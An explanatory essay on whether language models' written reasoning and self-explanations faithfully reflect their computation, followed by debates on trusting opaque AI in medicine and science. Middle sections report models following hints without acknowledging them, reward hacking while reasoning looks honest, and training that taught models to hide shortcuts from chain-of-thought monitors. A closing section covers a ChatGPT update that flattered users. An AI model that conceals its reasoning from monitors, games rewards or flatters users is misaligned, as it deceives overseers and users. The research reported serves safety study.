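A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so reasoning written before an answer can help cause it. An explanation written afterwards cannot have caused the answer, so it is faithful only if it correctly describes the computation that produced the answer. The model has some access to that computation because its attention can draw on activations from earlier tokens. But ordinary training rewards explanations that resemble good ones, and rarely checks them against the activations.

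*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states the condition for reasoning written in advance. If $P$ is the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer, the information that settles the answer should travel along

$$P \to C \to A,$$

and not along a shortcut $P \to A$ that bypasses the text. Researchers can test this by altering the text. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 340 + 68 = 408. Someone changes the 68 to 78, deletes the total and lets the model continue. If it now answers 418, the answer depends on the text. If it still answers 408, it may have used a shortcut, although it may also have corrected the mistake. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short and inserted errors into it, and found that the answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

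### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares an explanation given afterwards with the computation it was supposed to describe. Its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 show two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the exact last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

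When the researchers asked Claude how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The graph for the answer in this conversation showed the same features as before, so the explanation was right about adding 6 and 9 but wrong about the rest.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to add because training adjusted its parameters until its sums came out right. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, and nothing in training required its explanation to match the method it used.

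An experiment on the model itself supports part of the graph. The feature for 6 + 9 also fires when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication for each volume is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

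Even so, this is one sum on one model, and someone who asks "how did you get that?" may want to know what happened or may want grounds to believe the answer. Claude's reply is a good proof that 36 + 59 = 95 but a poor report of how the network computed it. Reporters sometimes quote a chatbot's account of its own failure, which is the same kind of explanation.

Reasoning that the model writes before its answer can also misrepresent how it reached that answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply a number by 5 and round down. When the number was $\sqrt{0.64}$, the model wrote that it was 0.8 and answered 4, and the graph showed it computing the root. In another prompt, the number was the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not work out unaided, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model again wrote 0.8, but the graph showed it working backwards from the user's 4 to a value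 that would produce it. The cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer was 3. A reader who saw only "0.8" could not tell whether the model had calculated it or worked backwards to it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the research, describes the model as settling on the result first and then finding steps that lead there.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

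Tracing a model's internals takes too long to do for thousands of answers, so most tests of written reasoning look only at inputs and outputs. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. If a model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

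The researchers used six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models on tasks that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

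Those models are now old. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, most of them newer, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor guide to it. The kind of hint also mattered:

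| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

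The sixth hint, which moved the target option to first place, changed too few answers to compare.

Young also tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in the earlier experiment and now scored 74.8%, so the higher scores do not show that models became twice as honest in a year. Young's hints were blunter, which probably made them easier to mention, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The results also depend on the scoring method. For Young's figures, Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning and judged whether the answer depended on the hint. A different procedure, which searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Some answers might also have moved to the hinted option by chance, in which case there was no influence to report.

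People who see only the final answer learn even less. Young searched the models' reasoning and answers for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short answer also has less room for such words.

### Preferences the model finds for itself

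Most of what influences a model at work is unlike a hint planted in an exam question. For example, a model acting as an assistant may search a user's email, find signs of the user's politics and adjust its advice. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including large ones released in 2026, on cases like this. In one case, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The model learns the user's leanings from the user's message or from a tool that it appears to have called. Either source may contain a plain summary or raw material such as a browsing history.

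They also asked more of the reasoning than a mention. Reasoning can note that the user is conservative without recording a decision to give a conservative answer, so they counted only reasoning that stated this decision. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference, and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, then the share that follow it without saying so is

$$U = F(1 - V).$$

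With $F = 0.5$ and $V = 0.6$, for example, one answer in five follows the preference without saying so.

In all 15 models, the decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the preference came from a tool rather than the user's message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The effect of raw material remained among texts that models had rated equally clear, so differences in clarity did not fully explain it.

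Instructions did not reliably help. When the team told models to name the source of every relevant fact and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap in $U$ between message and tool narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For the three Qwen models, it narrowed mostly because more answers followed preferences in the user's message without acknowledging them. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning made little difference.

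Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the user's preference, depending on the condition, but some may have matched by coincidence because each issue had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by including only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than any single rate, because coincidence should affect the message and tool conditions about equally.

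Another way to find out what the text leaves out is to look at the activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) reports an experiment with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning predicted whether it would use a hint, and did so as accurately as another model that read the complete reasoning. Probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate still. This suggests that the model has often largely settled on using the hint before it writes the steps, but a probe might only detect that a question is hard and that the model is therefore likely to need help.

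### When training penalises the reasoning

Developers want models to avoid shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. When a model writes "I'll just hard-code the expected output" in its reasoning, developers may be tempted to penalise that sentence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty on shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

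According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the 26% rise in signs means 26% more shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 by the end, 46 of them silent. The number of silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, but someone who tracked only the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement.

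In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as a reason why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the same pattern at OpenAI, where a model learned to hide its intentions from the monitor and continued to cheat.

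A penalty can have this effect without targeting the reasoning's content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those of the original model. The trained models took shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One plausible explanation is that the original model would have written about an honest attempt, so the penalty discouraged any other text.

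### When the model needs the text

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything about it, because the hint takes no working out. But each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the network can carry out in a row before it has to write something down. If a harder problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results in the text and read them back, which means that other readers can see them too.

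*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Sydney Von Arx (2025) for the finding that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. Von Arx, at the evaluation organisation METR, made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to do substantial work to get the answer from them. The reasoning then almost always showed that work. This matters for safety because planning an elaborate fraud is more like a long calculation than like copying a letter from a hint.

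Incomplete reasoning can also be useful to a monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, though not entirely so. Baker and colleagues reported that a monitor that read a coding model's reasoning caught 95% of its systematic cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. The benefit was much smaller for the user preferences that Gema and colleagues studied, where a model can lean towards a user's politics without the planning that cheating on a coding task takes. Their main monitor scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and seeing the reasoning added at most 0.02.

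Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the words may not mean what they appear to mean. A phrase could store information other than its ordinary meaning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Levy and colleagues (2025), who argue that a chain of thought is better understood as part of the computation's stored state than as a message to a reader. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often continue to write reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

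Models like Claude Mythos 5.2 are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so a task that required written steps from one model may not require them from the next.

### Whether models can report their internal states

Models may sometimes be able to report accurately on themselves, even though the explanation of 36 + 59 was wrong. To test this, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, and it must be one that a model couldn't guess from its training data.

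Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, met both conditions by giving models random preferences. They trained two OpenAI models to choose between options such as flats or loans according to arbitrary weights, so a model might give natural light a large weight and quiet a very small one. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each attribute mattered to their choices, the answers matched the weights fairly well. Training the models on correct reports also made their reports about other choices more accurate.

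In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a word, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injection when there was none. The model sometimes reported that something was unusual before it had written the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

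A model's internal activity may also contain information that its answers leave out. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answers usually denied the injection, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of it. When the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection could work, the model reported far more of the injections, with few extra false alarms.

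These experiments show a real but unreliable ability. Four injections out of five went unnoticed, and noticing an injected concept is much easier than explaining which of many ordinary influences produced a decision. Plunkett and colleagues tested something closer to what people want from an explanation, but a handful of trained preferences is much simpler than the influences behind a typical answer.

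### People who explain choices they did not make

Psychologists have run similar tests on people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost all denied that it could have had any effect.

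In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, some of which Nisbett and Wilson had chosen to influence a later answer. For example, learning "ocean" and "moon" made students more likely to say Tide when asked to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students usually gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide.

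Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with shared theories about why anyone would behave that way. In several of their experiments, outsiders who had only read a description gave much the same explanations as the participants. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this pattern, since it describes how people generally add.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting swaps they reported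 only later. Their reasons for the swapped faces were about as detailed and confident as their reasons for their real choices. When explaining a swapped photograph, one man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none.

Both experiments used trivial decisions and hid the real cause, so they don't show that people always invent their reasons. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but in some trials an interviewer first helped participants recall step by step how they had chosen. Participants then detected 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without help. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people report their thoughts more accurately while working on a problem than when asked afterwards why they did something. Language models seem to resemble people in this respect, because their written reasoning is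 most reliable when they use it to solve the problem.

### Whether machines are more opaque than people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that because human reasoning is also opaque, people who demand a detailed account of a machine's inner workings are applying a double standard. We accept a judge's reasons in terms of beliefs and goals without asking for a record of her neural activity, even though she may have been influenced by things she doesn't know about. On this view, a machine should give reasons of the same kind and at the same level, and need not explain itself better than a person does.

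The psychologist Nick Chater casts even more doubt on people's explanations of their own reasoning. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and motives to consult, and that the mind improvises reasons as it improvises everything else. If he is right, the true reason behind a person's decision may never have existed.

Peters (2022) replies in *Explainable AI Lacks Regulative Reasons* that this comparison considers only whether a reason correctly describes the past, when reasons also affect what people do next. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant and says the applicant's debts were too high. She may have invented this on the spot. But a colleague who heard her can object if the next day she approves someone with the same income and larger debts. She knows this and wants to appear consistent, so she tends to make later decisions fit the reason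 she gave. Her stated reasons then become a fair guide to her decisions, even if she invented the first one. An explanation that software attaches to a credit model's output does not change how the model treats the next applicant.

A later face experiment supports the mechanism Peters describes. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014), including Chater, asked participants to choose between the same faces again after the swaps. Participants had become more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected but had been led to believe they chose. This result is also compatible with Chater's account, in which people improvise by building on precedents from their earlier thoughts and actions.

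Language models are a harder case for Peters than credit models, because they can take their own earlier reasons as input. Within a conversation, a model that has written "debts above a third of income are too high" may well apply that rule to the next applicant. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when someone reverses the question in a new conversation. An objection in one conversation doesn't affect the next unless a developer retrains the model or the system stores what the model said.

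Peters is therefore right about most current systems, but the difference could shrink. A deployer could store all the reasons a model gives and check its later decisions against them. The human advantage is also smaller where nobody checks people's decisions for consistency. Criminal juries in England give no reasons, and an official who decides cases alone may never hear that two of her decisions conflict. Even an officer who seems consistent may not be honest, since she can follow her stated rule when watched and make biased exceptions at other times.

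Zerilli and colleagues are right that a machine's failure to report its inner workings does not by itself make it worse than a person, but their standard is too low where machines allow better tests. An auditor with access to a model can have it decide a case again with only the defendant's race changed, and can repeat this thousands of times without relying on what the model writes about its reasons. Nobody can run this test on a judge, who can't be made to forget the first decision.

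## Relying on results nobody can explain

People with a useful system that nobody can explain can rely on its track record, replace the system with one simple enough to understand, or check each output without examining how the system produced it. Much of the debate about these options concerns medicine, where doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands.

### Judging a system by its record

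The philosopher Alex John London defends relying on systems with a good record even when nobody can explain how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have long prescribed lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Doctors have also relied on explanations that were wrong. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because a theory of cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, London thinks accuracy backed by empirical evidence matters most in medical AI. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument, because it holds models to the same standards of evidence as other treatments.

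London's conditions are that a hospital use a system only for tasks it has been tested on, compare it with standard care in a trial that follows new patients, and keep auditing it afterwards. A high score on old records does not meet these conditions.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that even a reliable black box erodes care if doctors cannot explain their decisions to patients. Chan would allow black boxes for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions the doctor can confirm independently, like those of a spellchecker. The lithium comparison also leaves out that patients want to know why a drug was chosen for them. A psychiatrist cannot say exactly how lithium works, but she can say which symptoms led her to prescribe it. If a black box recommends the drug, she may not know that either. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity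 of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) developed the idea of relying on a track record into a general account for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. They adapted it from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that people are justified in a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true ones. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if an unreliable machine made it by luck. On Durán and Formanek's account, researchers are similarly justified in believing the result of a reliable simulation, even if they cannot follow its steps.

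Goldman did not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, and they list four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
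- expert knowledge.

The methods that supply this evidence must also be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, and they rate verification and validation as stronger.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the theory to machine learning and warns against equating reliability with a high score. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests the original network had found a real difference between the two sets. But a test on photographs from the same collection could not show that the difference had anything to do with crime. Durán points out that Ptolemy's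 astronomy also made accurate predictions while misrepresenting how the planets move.

### Why a good record hid the danger of asthma

Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a more dangerous case. Models had been trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The models rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals typically sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate.

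Suppose that 10% of all pneumonia patients die. Among those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that puts their risk at 5% is right about the patients in its training data, and right again about any test patients who received the same care. But if a hospital uses the model to decide who can safely go home, it will send home people with a 20% risk. The test measures

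$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) = 0.05,$$

while the decision depends on

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, no intensive care}) = 0.20.$$

More records of the same kind would only measure the first number more precisely.

London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which is what its data could show. A hospital could use it to find patients who need more than standard care. London adds that a readable model may even lead people to mistake its associations for causes.

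This is a good diagnosis of the mistake, but it does not explain how anyone would notice it. Doctors caught the fault, which validation on past records had missed, because they knew the asthma pattern was medically absurd. Caruana and colleagues preferred a transparent model because they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. Someone with only a black box could have found the same fault by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's file and watching the predicted risk fall, but only if they had thought to try it. A trial on new patients could also have exposed the fault, but it would have left some of them without the care they needed.

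### Using a model simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Adding an explanation afterwards does not solve the problem. If a simple explanation matched the black box on every input, people could use the explanation as the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about some cases, and the person relying on it may not know which.

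Deep networks often do no better than a short list of rules or a weighted sum when the data are structured and each input has a natural meaning, as in a table of incomes and debts. Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, calling it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". Peters (2024) quotes this passage in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* and also cites Gosiewska and colleagues (2021) and Janela and Bajorath (2022) in support.

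Rudin's claim applies to data someone has already prepared. A bank's raw records might contain thousands of dated payments. An analyst can reduce them to "payments missed in the past year", a number that a simple rule can use, but this is work that a network might otherwise have learned to do. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) gives an example from psychiatry, where specialists can measure the thickness of the cortex in brain scans and give a model that measurement instead of the pixels.

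People can do this only if they know what to measure. The radiologists in the X-ray study could not name what revealed a patient's race, so they could not have supplied it to a readable model. Evidence that black boxes are more accurate on images is easy to find but often informal. For example, The Edge Malaysia (2021) quotes the researcher Theodoros Evgeniou, who called them "by far the best AI model in terms of accuracy in medical imaging". The leading language systems are all large neural networks, and no readable model comes close to their abilities.

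Some systems could be made readable without losing accuracy, because publishing them would not change their predictions. One is COMPAS, an algorithm US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin's work, cited by Doboszewski and Elder (2026) in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, indicates that COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is too complex to follow.

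When a readable model is worse, refusing to use a black box also harms people. If a network finds 92 of every 100 tumours and the best readable model finds 88, a hospital that insists on readability misses four more in every 100. Hospitals and lenders can check for such a gap by training both kinds of model on their own data. But the pneumonia case shows that this comparison can favour the wrong model, because correcting the weight on asthma makes a model less accurate on past records but safer for deciding who goes home.

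### Checking the output instead of the process

Anyone can check that 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how a computer found them. Mathematicians can likewise check much harder results without knowing how they were found. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

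The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released was 17 million lines long. At one line per second, a person would need about 197 days without sleep to read it. Nobody had to, because it was written in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails, regardless of who or what wrote it. People still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, because the kernel does not check whether they match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

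A shorter version, of 76,000 lines, followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), an outside mathematician, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his computer checks confirmed both versions. The shorter one would take 21 hours to read at one line per second, which gives mathematicians a better chance of learning its ideas, although it did not make the theorem any more certain.

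A small theorem shows the difference between certainty and understanding. The product of three consecutive whole numbers, such as 4 × 5 × 6, is always a multiple of 6. One way to prove this is to divide the first number by 6 and check that the theorem holds for each of the six possible remainders. Another proof uses the fact that at least one of any three consecutive numbers is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Lean would accept both proofs, and both make the theorem certain. But the second explains why the theorem is true, and the same reasoning shows that the product of four consecutive numbers is always a multiple of 24.

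Lean can check a proof because the rules of proof settle what counts as correct, but no such rules settle whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a shadow on a scan is cancer. Evidence has to come from events, and it is often late or incomplete. A bank sees whether the borrowers it approved repay, but not whether those it refused would have. For other decisions, such as who should receive scarce medical care, people disagree about the right answer. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedure in such cases requires an explanation as well as accuracy.

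People can still test some outputs, though testing takes time and money. Durán describes how researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and papers, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A clinical trial can test that suggestion even if nobody knows how the system arrived at it. Peters notes more generally that where an idea came from often doesn't matter in science, because researchers judge it by the evidence they gather afterwards.

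Astronomers who make images of black holes have no such direct test. Their telescopes collect so little of the signal that many very different images fit the data. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can still trust an opaque method, and have little need for it to be explainable, if other methods independently check its results. But they find that the physical simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are themselves opaque. If a network were trained on those simulations, its agreement with them would not be an independent check.

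### Turning machine results into human understanding

Mario Krenn, who researches AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will produce, probably in the near future, solutions that work but that physicists cannot follow. He calls this the "dystopia of future science". According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he finds it unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

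Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, worried more broadly that computational methods push people away from the centre of science. Ratti replies that scientists keep control over parts of the process that Humphreys neglects, and that control comes in degrees. Scientists have more control the more a method's results meet the standards of their field and the better they can trace how the method works. By this account, a Lean proof gives mathematicians a great deal of control because every step meets their standard, even if they cannot trace how Claude found it.

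Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people what a machine had learned. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself and plays better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The researchers looked for concepts that might explain why AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another. They represented each concept as a list of numbers $v$, with as many zeros as possible, such that

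$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations in the preferred line and a worse one. They then discarded 97.6% of the concepts because another network could not learn them well enough from examples. Of the rest, they kept those that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between humans.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

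| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if the concepts are independent, the spread of these changes implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average is less certain than reported.

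Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have helped to rule this out. The researchers made this comparison with a neural network as the student, and the network learned much less from random positions, but they did not repeat it with people. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

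In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could safely sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

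Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely and warn that their description may not capture its depth. The 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but then chose another. The grandmasters seem to have learned part of a skill that nobody could fully put into words. That may be enough to win a chess game, but a physicist has to explain a result to other physicists. Newsroom America also notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

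### Whether science can depend on tools no one can answer for

Scientists also depend on results they have not checked. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, observes that research teams divide their work so much that no member can vouch for all of it, so members have to trust one another. She distinguishes this trust from reliance on a tool, which can disappoint people but cannot betray them. On the view she reconstructs, scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if someone trustworthy understands it and takes responsibility for it. She argues that nobody can do this for an opaque AI system, which leaves scientists relying on it blindly.

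Peters replied that this standard is too strict. Taking responsibility for a system could mean understanding everything that leads to its outputs, or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. Parents are usually liable for damage their three-year-old causes, although they don't understand everything in the child's brain. Researchers do not fully understand their own thinking either, so demanding full understanding would rule out trusting any scientist. Peters also fears that Koskinen's view would give companies an excuse to disown the systems they build.

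Koskinen (2024), quoted in Peters's *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), responds that someone must be able to explain the criteria for individual classifications on request. Classifying involves value judgements. For example, if a researcher uses a network to sort a million scans into "healthy" and "diseased", the researcher has to weigh missed cases against false alarms, and the balance between them may differ across groups of patients without the researcher knowing. Koskinen accepts that developers can be morally and legally responsible for such a tool, but denies that they can take informed responsibility for its conclusions. This distinction weakens the comparison with parents, who may have to pay for a window their child broke but cannot vouch for the child's account of what happened.

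Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease, points to plaques on the scan, and cites her training and past accuracy. If these are good enough reasons, software that highlights what a network used and reports its accuracy could provide similar ones. Peters does not claim that reliability alone is enough. He also wants developers to compare several explanation methods, and to hide the highlighted features to see whether performance drops. Hiding the features is a much stronger test, because explanation methods can agree with one another and still be wrong.

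Peters is right that science cannot require full transparency, but the neuroradiologist can answer questions about this patient and correct her own reasoning. A developer can often vouch only for how well a system performed on certain cases. That is enough for a study that needs only the system's overall error rate, but not for one that depends on the reasons for each classification. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids this problem because mathematicians can rely on Lean's kernel, which people wrote and can explain, instead of trusting Claude.

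## What engineers, operators and users each know

Most systems in daily use have no checker like Lean's kernel. Engineers see training scores, managers see test results, operators see a screen or a road, and users see an answer. Each group has to trust the others for the rest, and some of the facts that would matter most after a failure go unrecorded.

An April 2025 update to ChatGPT illustrates this at every stage, from data collection to use. OpenAI found that the update flattered people and withdrew it within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update and decided to launch it.

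### How an update to ChatGPT came to flatter people

After the update, the model's replies complimented users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, all of which OpenAI calls sycophancy.

Part of the trouble came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers, which the update added to the signals that guide training. Engineers can count the ratings and match them to answers. But they have to assume that a thumbs-up marks a good answer, because they can't tell from the rating whether the user checked the facts or enjoyed the praise.

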